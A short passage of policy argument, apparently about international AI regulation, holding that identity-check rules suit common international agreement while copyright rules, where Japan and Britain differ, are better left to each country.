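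Countries could therefore agree on a few common rules and keep their differences elsewhere. Identity checks are a good candidate, because one lax provider can serve customers from anywhere and the harm can cross borders. Copyright is a weaker candidate, because Japan and Britain have made different choices about how to balance developers against artists, and a single worldwide rule would force at least one of them to give up its own choice.
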